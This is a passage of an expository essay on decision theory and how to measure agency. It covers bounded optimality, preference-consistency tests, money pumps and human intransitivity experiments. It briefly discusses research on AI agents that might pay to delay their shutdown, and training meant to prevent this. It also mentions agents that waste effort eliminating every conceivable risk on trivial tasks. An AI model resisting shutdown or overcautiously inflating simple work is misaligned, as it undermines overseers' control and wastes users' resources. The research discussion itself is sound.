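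In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away. This small world has two states, a good egg and a rotten one, and six outcomes, ranging from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs. It leaves out whether washing the saucer will make the cook miss a train. If it will, using the saucer may be a bad choice in reality even if it is the best one in the small world. The cook can add the train to the description, but something else may still be missing. Savage looked for a rule that would say when a small world is good enough, but admitted he had trouble finding one people could use.

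A complete description of the world would also have to include the agent itself. AIXI avoids this problem because it acts on its world from outside. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast such a player with Emmy, an agent that is part of the world it is trying to change.

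Emmy is smaller than its world, so its memory can't hold a complete model of that world, including Emmy itself, unless the world is very repetitive. AIXI learns by starting with a list of possible worlds and shifting weight towards those that fit its observations. Emmy can't learn this way, because nothing on its list would be fully accurate. AIXI has a similar problem if it meets another AIXI. It considers only computable worlds, but AIXI isn't computable, so a world that contains a second one isn't on its list, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains.

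Emmy's own choices are also facts about its world, which makes it hard to say what would happen if it chose differently. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If it knows itself so well that it is certain it will take the $5, it can't calculate the expected utility of taking the $10 in the usual way, because that requires dividing by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero.

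An agent that relies on logical proofs can make a worse mistake. For example, a program might look for a proof of the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If it finds a proof, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If a proof exists, the program will take the $5, so "I take the $10" is false. In logic a false premise implies anything, so the whole sentence is true. The program can prove that a proof of the sentence would make it true, and by Löb's theorem, any sentence with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the program will find the proof and take the $5.

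People and AI systems have no difficulty taking the $10, because they don't choose by proving theorems about their complete source code. The puzzle is a problem for the definition of the ideal, because it isn't clear what "the action with the best expected result" means for an agent that can predict itself perfectly.

Researchers have partly repaired the theory. One approach gives the agent a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. The agent can then include others like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. They also studied a simpler repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this version never properly learns that its reward always equals its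 last action. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

### When to stop thinking

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed a more practical way to choose, which he called "satisficing". As *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes it, the decision-maker sets an aspiration level and searches only until an option meets it. The firm's agent could accept the first offer below £4 a ream, without finding out how many other suppliers exist. But the firm will overpay if the limit is too high, and the agent may search for ever if it is too low, so something has to determine the limit.

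One answer is to treat thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. Following earlier work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. A system should stop thinking when no computation has a positive value.

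Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that tests sites for precious metals before it digs. In a simplified version for the firm's agent, suppose the usual supplier's offer will save £10. Supplier B's complicated contract will save either £30 or nothing, with equal probability, and supplier C's will save either £20 or nothing. The agent has both contracts and can work out B's terms in three minutes and C's in two, but each minute costs £1.

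If the agent chooses without thinking, it should pick B, which has an expected saving of £15. If it works out B's terms first, half the time it will find a saving of £30. It should then stop, because C can't do better. The other half of the time, B is worthless and the agent can fall back on the usual £10. It should then work out C's terms, which raises its expected saving from £10 to £15 at a cost of £2. The whole strategy is worth

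0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (15 − 2) − 3 = £18.50.

Starting with B's contract is therefore worth £18.50 − £15 = £3.50. Starting with C's contract would give only £17.50 overall. If each minute cost £3 instead, neither calculation would be worth its cost, so the agent should choose B without reading either contract.

Deciding which contracts to read also takes time. With ten suppliers, the agent could read the contracts in more than three million different orders, and the best one to read next may depend on what it has found so far. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing which options to evaluate is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every such problem quickly. This holds even if evaluating an option takes a single step and its value can only be −1, 0 or 1.

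Dividing time between problems is hard even when the agent knows exactly what more thinking will achieve. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that plans overnight delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing time, it does best to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, where the savings are large but take longer to find. One extra hour changes the whole schedule, so the company can't find the best schedule by choosing the best use of each hour in turn.

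An agent could think about whether further planning is worthwhile, but that would take time too, and so would deciding whether to think about it. To avoid an endless regress, the agent must at some point follow a rule without first working out whether the rule is worth following.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, deal with the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the situations the machine will meet. In symbols, it is the program l that maximises

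V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, E is the set of situations with their probabilities, and V is the average utility that results. The time a program spends thinking affects V directly, because the world keeps changing while the program runs.

A chess program that always finds the right move eventually, but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, would lose every tournament game on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results against a given set of opponents. Finding that program may be extremely hard, but the programmer or a training process can do the search in advance, and every later decision benefits from it.

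Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for some simple machines, such as a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose the sorter has three reading methods. The first takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. If a new letter arrives every 6 seconds, the best program always uses the second method, because the third is too slow and would jam the sorter. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program always uses the method with the highest quality after that reduction. In both cases the best program follows one fixed rule without evaluating the alternatives.

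Resource-rational analysis applies a similar idea to people and animals, explaining their habits and rules of thumb as good ways of using limited time and attention. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) summarises a version in which the agent's utility function includes a penalty for thinking. This is useful if researchers can measure that penalty independently. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any mistake by saying that avoiding it would have taken too much thought.

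Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, looked for this kind of economy in language models. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models a set of variables and some experimental results, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. The models could test one pair at a time or use each result to eliminate many pairs at once. They mostly tested pairs one by one when there were three variables, which make three pairs, but moved towards elimination when there were 16 variables, which make 120. This shift was smaller when the hidden rule meant that each result eliminated few pairs.

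Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had become resource-rational without any explicit reward for saving effort. Another possible explanation is that the models learned from human writing which method suits which puzzle. Agents built on language models can still waste effort. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) criticises agents that try to eliminate every conceivable risk on a trivial task, and proposes measuring the waste by comparing the resources an agent used with the minimum the task required.

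### Good agents that don't look like maximisers

The best program for a machine may rely on habits and rules, so it can look less like an expected-utility maximiser than a worse program does. A chess program that tried to examine every game would imitate the ideal most closely, but it would lose to one that plays its openings from memory and looks a few moves ahead. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in its match against Kasparov, who examined about three a second by IBM's estimate, but it won by only 3½ to 2½. The amount a player searches is therefore a poor measure of its agency.

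So a system that follows a fixed rule isn't necessarily a poor agent. An observer needs to know whether the rule is the best the system could do with its time and hardware, and whether the system would switch to planning when planning was worth the effort. The firm's agent may reorder from the same supplier every month without comparing prices, which is sensible if prices rarely change. If it carries on after the price has doubled, that is much better evidence of weak goal-directedness than its use of a fixed rule.

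Bounded optimality can't replace the original scale, because it measures how well a system uses what it has rather than how much it can do. A thermostat's one rule may well be the best possible program for a device with one sensor and one switch, and a rock is trivially optimal because it has no other program to run. People are probably much further from making the best use of their brains.

Defenders of the ideal reply that a standard can be useful even if nothing meets it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in his 2007 paper *2006*, called AIXI a yardstick for practical approaches to general AI. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, and use it to set an upper limit on what any future system could learn from a given amount of data. They compare it to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. But engineers can use thermodynamics to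 calculate an engine's maximum possible efficiency and see how far theirs falls short, whereas nobody can calculate AIXI's score.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests a more modest standard, which is whether a decision was reasonable given the information, time and resources the agent had at the time. This is probably the fairer test of whether to trust an agent with a job, but it doesn't measure how much better the decision could have been.

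The ideal works best as a standard for problems small enough to solve completely. The seven-piece chess tables give the result of perfect play, so anyone can count how often a program throws away a win in those endings. For larger problems, people often judge a decision by how it turned out. The firm could look back over a year of prices and work out the cheapest orders its agent could have placed. But judging the agent this way would penalise it for price changes nobody could have predicted, just as judging by outcome would make saying yes to the 13th note a mistake.

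## Testing whether choices fit one set of preferences

A second common way to place a system on the scale is to ask how nearly a single utility function could account for all its choices. An expected-utility maximiser's choices never contradict one another, because they all come from one such function. It is fairly easy to check a system's choices for contradictions, whereas nobody can check whether it has weighed every possible future. Unlike a score such as MEG, this test doesn't require the observer to propose a goal, only to have a list of the system's choices and the options available each time.

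### Counting cycles

The simplest test is to offer a system every pair of options from a list and look for cycles, in which it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No utility function fits a cycle, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

There is a quick way to count them. In a group of three options without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. Adding up the pairs that each option beats therefore gives the number of triples without a cycle, and

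cycles = number of triples − Σ w(w − 1)/2,

where w is the number of times the system picked a given option. Suppose the firm's paper-buying agent compares five suppliers two at a time, and picks them 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. The sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, and five suppliers form ten triples, so two of the triples are cycles. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a score by dividing it by the largest possible number of cycles, which is five here, and subtracting the result from 1. The agent scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

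That may be too harsh, since reversing a single choice would remove both cycles. With ten options, a single mistake, choosing the worst over the best, creates eight cycles.

Short tests have the opposite fault of being too easy to pass. Someone who tosses a coin for each choice between pairs of three options will avoid a cycle three times out of four, because only two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. With five options the coin-tosser avoids a cycle 12% of the time, and with ten options about once in ten million. A long test can still be too easy, since almost anyone who prefers more money to less will rank ten different sums without a cycle.

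A cycle of choices doesn't always mean the system has cyclic preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes someone who prefers mint choc chip ice cream to mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them, and so picks at random when pistachio is one of the options. They might choose mint over pistachio on Monday, pistachio over mint choc chip on Tuesday, and mint choc chip over mint on Wednesday. If the random choices are like fair coin tosses, this cycle will appear one time in four. Offering each pair several times would reveal the difference, because someone with cyclic preferences would choose the same way each time.

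Treating a group as a single agent can also produce a cycle. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, imagines a three-member company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Testers also need a rule for when two options count as the same. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless "staying at home like a coward" is a different outcome from "staying at home". But if testers may split outcomes as finely as they like, every cycle disappears, for the same reason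 that some utility function fits any behaviour. Gustafsson's rule is to separate two outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other.

### Choices from budgets

Economists often test consistency by looking at what people buy. If someone buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, we can infer that they prefer the first, since they could have bought the second and had money left over. Economists call this a revealed preference.

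Suppose the firm's agent has £10 to spend on paper and ink. When paper costs £1 a ream and ink costs £2 a bottle, it buys 2 reams and 4 bottles. When paper costs £2 and ink costs £1, it buys 4 reams and 2 bottles. Each purchase costs £10. But at the first prices the second basket would have cost 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8, and at the second prices the first basket would also have cost £8. So each purchase reveals a preference for the basket that the agent turned down the other time. (It bought more of whichever product was dearer.)

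The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a list of purchases contains no conflict of this kind, including longer cycles, then some utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains the list. He later proposed an index of how serious the conflicts are. We multiply every budget by the same fraction, and infer that the buyer preferred the chosen basket to another only if the other would have cost less than the reduced budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the conflicts disappear.

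At 0.9, the agent's budget shrinks to £9. The other basket costs £8, so the conflict remains. At 0.8, the budget is £8 and the other basket is no longer cheaper, so the conflict disappears and the index is 0.8. The agent bought roughly like a consistent shopper who wastes up to a fifth of the money.

An index of 1.0 would mean that the choices don't conflict even at the full budget, so one utility function fits them exactly. But an agent could score 1.0 without buying what the firm needed, for example by spending the whole budget on ink every time.

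In a conflict between choices, the index depends on the rejected basket whose cost was closest to the budget. If one of the rejected baskets had cost £9.90 and the other still £8, the index would be 0.99, because shrinking the budgets by 1% would remove the conflict. The test also assumes that the buyer's wants stay the same between purchases, which may not be true of a firm that has just run out of ink.

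Two budgets are also a very weak test. A buyer who picks a point at random along each budget line makes conflicting choices only by taking less than 3⅓ reams when paper is cheap and less than 3⅓ bottles when ink is cheap. Each of these has a probability of 1/3, so the random buyer scores a perfect 1.0 eight times out of nine. If prices stayed the same and only the budget grew, nobody who spent it all could fail, because the smaller budget could never have bought the later basket. In 1987, Stephen Bronars suggested putting simulated random buyers through the same budgets and treating a score of 1.0 as impressive only if most of them fail.

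### Choices between gambles

A system could pass both of these tests and still not maximise expected utility, because neither test involves probabilities. Testing that requires gambles.

For the traveller in the earlier holiday example, a guaranteed trip to Bangkok was as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, which made Bangkok worth 0.75. If we halve both chances and leave Amsterdam as the alternative, a 50% chance of Bangkok should be as good as a 37.5% chance of Cardiff. Suppose the traveller instead needs a 45% chance of Cardiff to find the two equally good. That would make Bangkok worth 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and no utility function gives Bangkok both values. With a longer list of gambles, a tester can work out the utilities from half of the answers and count how many of the other answers those utilities predict.

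An agent can turn down a bet that makes money on average and still pass this test. Bales describes a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, for an average gain of £3. Someone who badly needs the £4 can refuse the bet and still maximise expected utility, because the theory doesn't require each extra pound to add the same utility. A tester also learns little from choices where one option is plainly better, such as between an 80% and a 60% chance of the same prize.

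### Money pumps

The money pump is the usual argument that inconsistency is a real defect and not only a failure to fit a piece of mathematics. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the inconsistent agent, that leaves the agent worse off for certain.

In Gustafsson's example, an academic in 1955 is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. They would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, because the job has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original offer again but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the process.

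An academic who sees the scheme coming can escape it. Suppose for simplicity that the dean charges only for the last swap. The academic knows that once they held the associate post, they would pay $20 to return to the full professorship. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave them with a full professorship minus $20, which they like less than the assistant post they get from the first swap. So they accept the first swap, refuse the second and lose nothing.

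Gustafsson agrees that foresight protects the academic in this version, but describes another in which it doesn't. The dean first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship undisturbed for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that, the assistant post. The academic works backwards. They would accept the last offer, since they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate one. This makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, so they pay the $20. They could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers. With enough extra rounds, the loss can exceed $1,000,000.

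The academic might escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it. Gustafsson replies that refusing the last offer would be irrational, because the academic prefers that job, all things considered. If the resolution changes what they prefer, they have escaped only by giving up their cyclic preferences, which suggests something was wrong with those preferences.

A similar scheme works on someone who values gambles inconsistently. Suppose a traveller prefers a certain trip to Bangkok to an 80% chance of Cardiff, but prefers a 20% chance of Cardiff to a 25% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam as the consolation prize throughout. No expected-utility maximiser could have both preferences, because the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. The traveller holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a final draw, which then gives an 80% chance of Cardiff. A travel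 agent plans to offer anyone who reaches the final draw a certain trip to Bangkok instead. The traveller knows they would accept, which would turn the ticket into a 25% chance of Bangkok. They prefer the 20% chance of Cardiff they have now, so they pay the agent £1 not to make the offer, even though they could refuse it.

Continuity is the one axiom for which Gustafsson finds no true money pump. Someone who would not accept any risk of death for a second candy bar violates it. They will pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, and also pay a penny to avoid a risk a million times smaller. They get a little safety for the penny, so this isn't a certain loss, though it looks foolish.

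### From money pumps to a prediction about AI

Some writers use these arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and act more like the rational agents of economics.

The same prediction holds without a swindler. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, considers a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, moving the money would save more people. An administrator who never wastes lives this way must act as if a life had one consistent price, even if they would be horrified to name it. The price can be inexact, because some options cost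 more than the money left. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But people may be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more capable than they are, so it will look consistent to them.

Many people have cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any system that doesn't maximise expected utility can suffer a needless loss. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with losses. The complete class theorem does link avoiding needless losses to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are used to defend those two conditions, but they rely on further assumptions about how agents choose. The prediction that machines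 will come to maximise expected utility could be true without a theorem behind it, but it is only as well supported as those assumptions.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley mainly challenges the completeness axiom. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a gap in their preferences, which the axiom forbids.

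A gap can lead to a loss. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the owner has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley proposes avoiding this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. The owner who gave up the egg will then refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. If the owner has transitive preferences and some foresight, this policy never requires acting against a preference.

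Gustafsson has a stronger scheme, which forces a cautious owner to pay. A dealer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as the owner accepts one:

1. Keep the egg for a fee of $1.
2. Keep the egg for a fee of $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner again works backwards. They might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third could therefore leave them with the album minus $1, and couldn't lead to anything they prefer to the album, so they would take the album. The second offer is then a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and they might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave them with the egg minus $2, and couldn't lead to anything they prefer to the egg minus $1. So they pay the dollar, although they could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

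Thornley's policy defeats this scheme too. An owner who has refused to pay $1 won't later pay $2, and one who has refused the album won't later pay a dollar to get it, so either can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson objects that a rational agent should consider only the options still available and treat those it has turned down as sunk costs. Thornley answers that this hardly matters for machines. People can make a plan and stick to it, and if engineers can train machines to do the same, money pumps give those machines no reason to fill the gaps.

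Thornley seems to have the stronger argument here for predicting how an AI will behave. Bales suspects, but doesn't argue in detail, that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour. Thornley's reply is less helpful to the academic with cyclic preferences, who can escape the dean only by refusing a job they prefer.

Thornley even proposes putting gaps in AI agents' preferences on purpose, by training an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time before somebody shuts it down. Such an agent might prefer to leave more money in its user's account after an hour's work, and likewise after a day's work. But it would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, whatever the sums involved, so it wouldn't pay anything to delay its shutdown. Thornley and colleagues trained some simple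 agents this way, by lowering their reward when they repeatedly chose the same length. These agents choose at random between different lengths, so counting cycles could give them a poor score for a feature that makes them safer.

### How strong is the pressure?

AI Impacts defends a weaker form of the prediction, in which there is pressure towards consistency but other things may outweigh it. Its example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by switching to one that allows only evening visits. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that offers less than the original $5 one.

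An outside observer could always say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it really has separate preferences for saving money and for a better membership, and weights them differently in different comparisons, then both the assistant and whoever built it have a reason to change how it chooses. The change will probably produce a thriftier version of the same assistant, rather than one that wants this particular sequence for its own sake.

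Training can supply some of this pressure. If engineers reward the firm's agent for the money left at the end of the month, every circular trade lowers its reward. But this affects only the kinds of trade that come up in training.

Bales doubts that the pressure is strong enough to make a system fully consistent. A money pump is a danger only if somebody knows about the cycle in an agent's preferences, wants to exploit it and can supply the goods. A swindler who can do all that could usually lie to or threaten the agent instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Many company boards in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote, even though majority voting can produce cycles, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm.

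Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. Checking them takes computation, and the engineers could have put the same effort into teaching the system to understand the stock market. The change may be bad by the system's own standards too. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and helps to train a successor with no cycle, which prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, even though its predecessor considers A worse than C.

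Bales concludes that advanced AI will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk. This conclusion is much weaker than the original prediction, but it fits the evidence better. AI Impacts takes a similar view, pointing out that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of pressure to be consistent.

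### Consistency without agency

A system under no pressure can still be perfectly consistent. Nobody can pump money out of a rock, because a rock never trades, and a record of always staying put contains no conflicts. A thermostat has one preference and never acts against it. A chess program that gives each move a fixed score and plays the highest-scoring one can't have cyclic preferences among the moves it has scored, even if the scores are so bad that it loses every game.

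Rohin Shah's program that always picks the option whose name begins with A shows that this problem extends beyond simple objects. If we extend its rule to full alphabetical order, its choices will never form a cycle, however many options there are, because alphabetical order is a ranking. Given a budget for paper and ink, it will spend everything on ink and get an Afriat index of 1.0. A tester could expose the rule by renaming the options, but this would test what the program responds to, and its consistency score would stay perfect under each set of names.

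People often fail consistency tests that use gambles, yet they can steer far more outcomes than a thermostat can. Ranking the five cases by consistency alone would put the thermostat above the person. Avoiding guaranteed losses also doesn't show what a system wants, so a safety assessor can't tell from a perfect score whether the system will seek money, save lives or do nothing.

Consistency matters more once there is other evidence that a system has goals. AI Impacts compares an inconsistent agent to a company that keeps changing its chief executive, so it expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next. Even with plenty of money and talent, such a company will get less done than a rival that keeps to either plan.

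## How consistent human goals are, and why they conflict

People are the clearest example of agents with goals, so their results on these tests show how inconsistent an agent can be and still get things done. In several experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers looked for cycles in people's preferences, but chance could explain any they found. The psychologist Amos Tversky then designed gambles to produce such cycles.

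### Choices that go in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered Harvard students two gambles at a time from this list:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, so 7/24 and 8/24 looked almost the same. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in chance and take the bigger prize when they compared neighbours on the list, but to take the better chance when they compared a with e. In a first session, eight of 18 students tended to do this. Those eight came back once a week for five weeks and made 20 choices between each pair.

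The usual choices of six of the eight students formed a cycle. One student chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 16 times, c over d 19 times and d over e every time, but chose e over a 15 times. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

Tversky had selected both the gambles and the students, so the experiment shows that people can make cyclic choices but not how often they do. Of 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did with a version in which the chances were further apart.

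### Cyclic preferences or changing ones?

A cycle in someone's usual choices doesn't prove that they ever had a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a professor who lets a student offer her two meeting places and picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different place each day, so the order from nearest to furthest changes. It is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Monday; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesday; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Friday. Two-thirds of the time, she picks the alumni centre over the library, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre equally often. Her preferences are transitive every day, but her majority choices form a cycle, like the votes of the three-member company board.

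Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If someone has transitive preferences at every moment, however often those preferences change, their choices must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Suppose someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%. Both must be true on at least 80% of occasions, and on those occasions a transitive person also prefers A to C. If they choose A over C only 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of transitive preferences can explain their choices. The professor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes the test.

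Tversky's student broke the rule. They always chose d over e, so whenever they preferred a to d, they should also have preferred a to e. But they chose a over d 60% of the time and a over e only 25% of the time, which gives 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35, above the limit of 1. Of the eight students, only this one broke the rule by clearly more than chance could explain.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened and three sets of five gambles, again with 20 choices for each pair. Of the 54 sets of choices, two failed the test, both from the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three failures. They also reanalysed 107 older data sets, of which four failed, but those data sets pooled many people's choices, so they give little evidence about any one person.

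The test is lenient, though. Someone with a fixed cyclic preference who picks the wrong option a third of the time makes the same choices as the professor, and so passes too. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a model with intransitive preferences might also fit their data. Passing the test therefore shows only that transitive preferences that change could explain the choices.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to distinguish real preferences from mistakes. People take longer over close decisions and make more mistakes in them, so mistakes should tend to be slow. If someone chooses x more often than y overall, and also among the choices they made within one second, two seconds and every other time limit, the researchers conclude that the person really prefers x.

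They applied this to two earlier experiments with lotteries, in which 60 people made 960 choices each and 30 people made 200 each. For the average participant in the first experiment, the method could establish every preference in 21% of the loops of lotteries, and 19% of those loops were real cycles. In the second experiment, the figures were 54% and 14%. One participant preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance of $450 to the 41% chance of $400. This reverses the pattern in Tversky's students, who chose the larger prize when two lotteries were similar and the better chance when they were further apart.

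Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their result as conclusive. It is better evidence than choice frequencies alone, but it assumes that a stronger preference always means a faster choice. If people also choose quickly for other reasons, such as a habit of picking certain kinds of lottery, some of these cycles could still be mixtures.

Some lotteries produce cyclic preferences more often than others. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: £2, £4 or £9 in the first, £1, £6 or £8 in the second, and £3, £5 or £7 in the third. All three pay £5 on average, but the first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible combinations, the second pays more than the third in five, and the third pays more than the first in five. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and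 the third to the first. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) found that cycles could be the most common pattern with lotteries inspired by this mathematical paradox. Elsewhere, the cycles that theorists predict often fail to appear. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports this for the cycles predicted by regret theory. So some people do have cyclic preferences, but mostly among options that are close in value or were designed to produce cycles.

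### Prices, certainty and delay

Other inconsistencies are much easier to find. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared the bets people choose with the prices they put on them. In a typical pair, one bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the other gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they chose the safer one.

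Someone might demand at least $6 to sell a risky bet but accept $4 for a safer one, which suggests they value the risky bet more. If they still choose the safer bet when offered either one, psychologists call this a preference reversal.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments designed to discredit this finding as applied to economics. Reversals followed 56% of choices of the safer bet when nothing was at stake and 70% when people played for real money, which counts against the suspicion that participants reversed because they had no reason to think hard. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) found fewer reversals when people made choices than when they named prices. They also reduced the rate by having several people value the bets in a market, although, as Collins and James (2015)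 point out, that no longer tests one person deciding alone.

The Allais choices, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, test the independence axiom. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky gave a simple version to 95 people in 1979. When they offered a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% chose the certain sum. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The same pattern cost the traveller £1 at the travel agent's.

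Allais's own version adds a shared outcome. Suppose someone prefers 17 francs for certain to a gamble with a 15% chance of 23 francs, an 80% chance of 17 and a 5% chance of nothing. If nothing has a utility of zero, then

U(17) > 0.15 × U(23) + 0.80 × U(17), so 0.20 × U(17) > 0.15 × U(23).

An expected-utility maximiser who prefers a certain 17 francs to a 75% chance of 23 should also prefer a 20% chance of 17 francs to a 15% chance of 23, because the second choice only divides both probabilities by five. Many people who take the certain 17 francs choose the 15% chance of 23 in the second case.

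Mistakes could produce some of this. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that dividing every chance by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes the second choice much closer and errors more common. Someone who always prefers the safer option would then often pick the bigger prize by accident, but only in the second choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues agree in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* that the earlier evidence couldn't exclude this. They had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times, and timed them. Using the response times, they could establish a preference in almost 90% of cases, and the Allais pattern still appeared often among those preferences. So people really do give certainty extra weight, which no expected-utility maximiser would do.

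People also reverse their preferences as rewards come closer. In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These imply annual interest rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so people were far more impatient about the coming month than about a month in the distant future.

A common formula for this gives a reward of size A after a delay of D days the value

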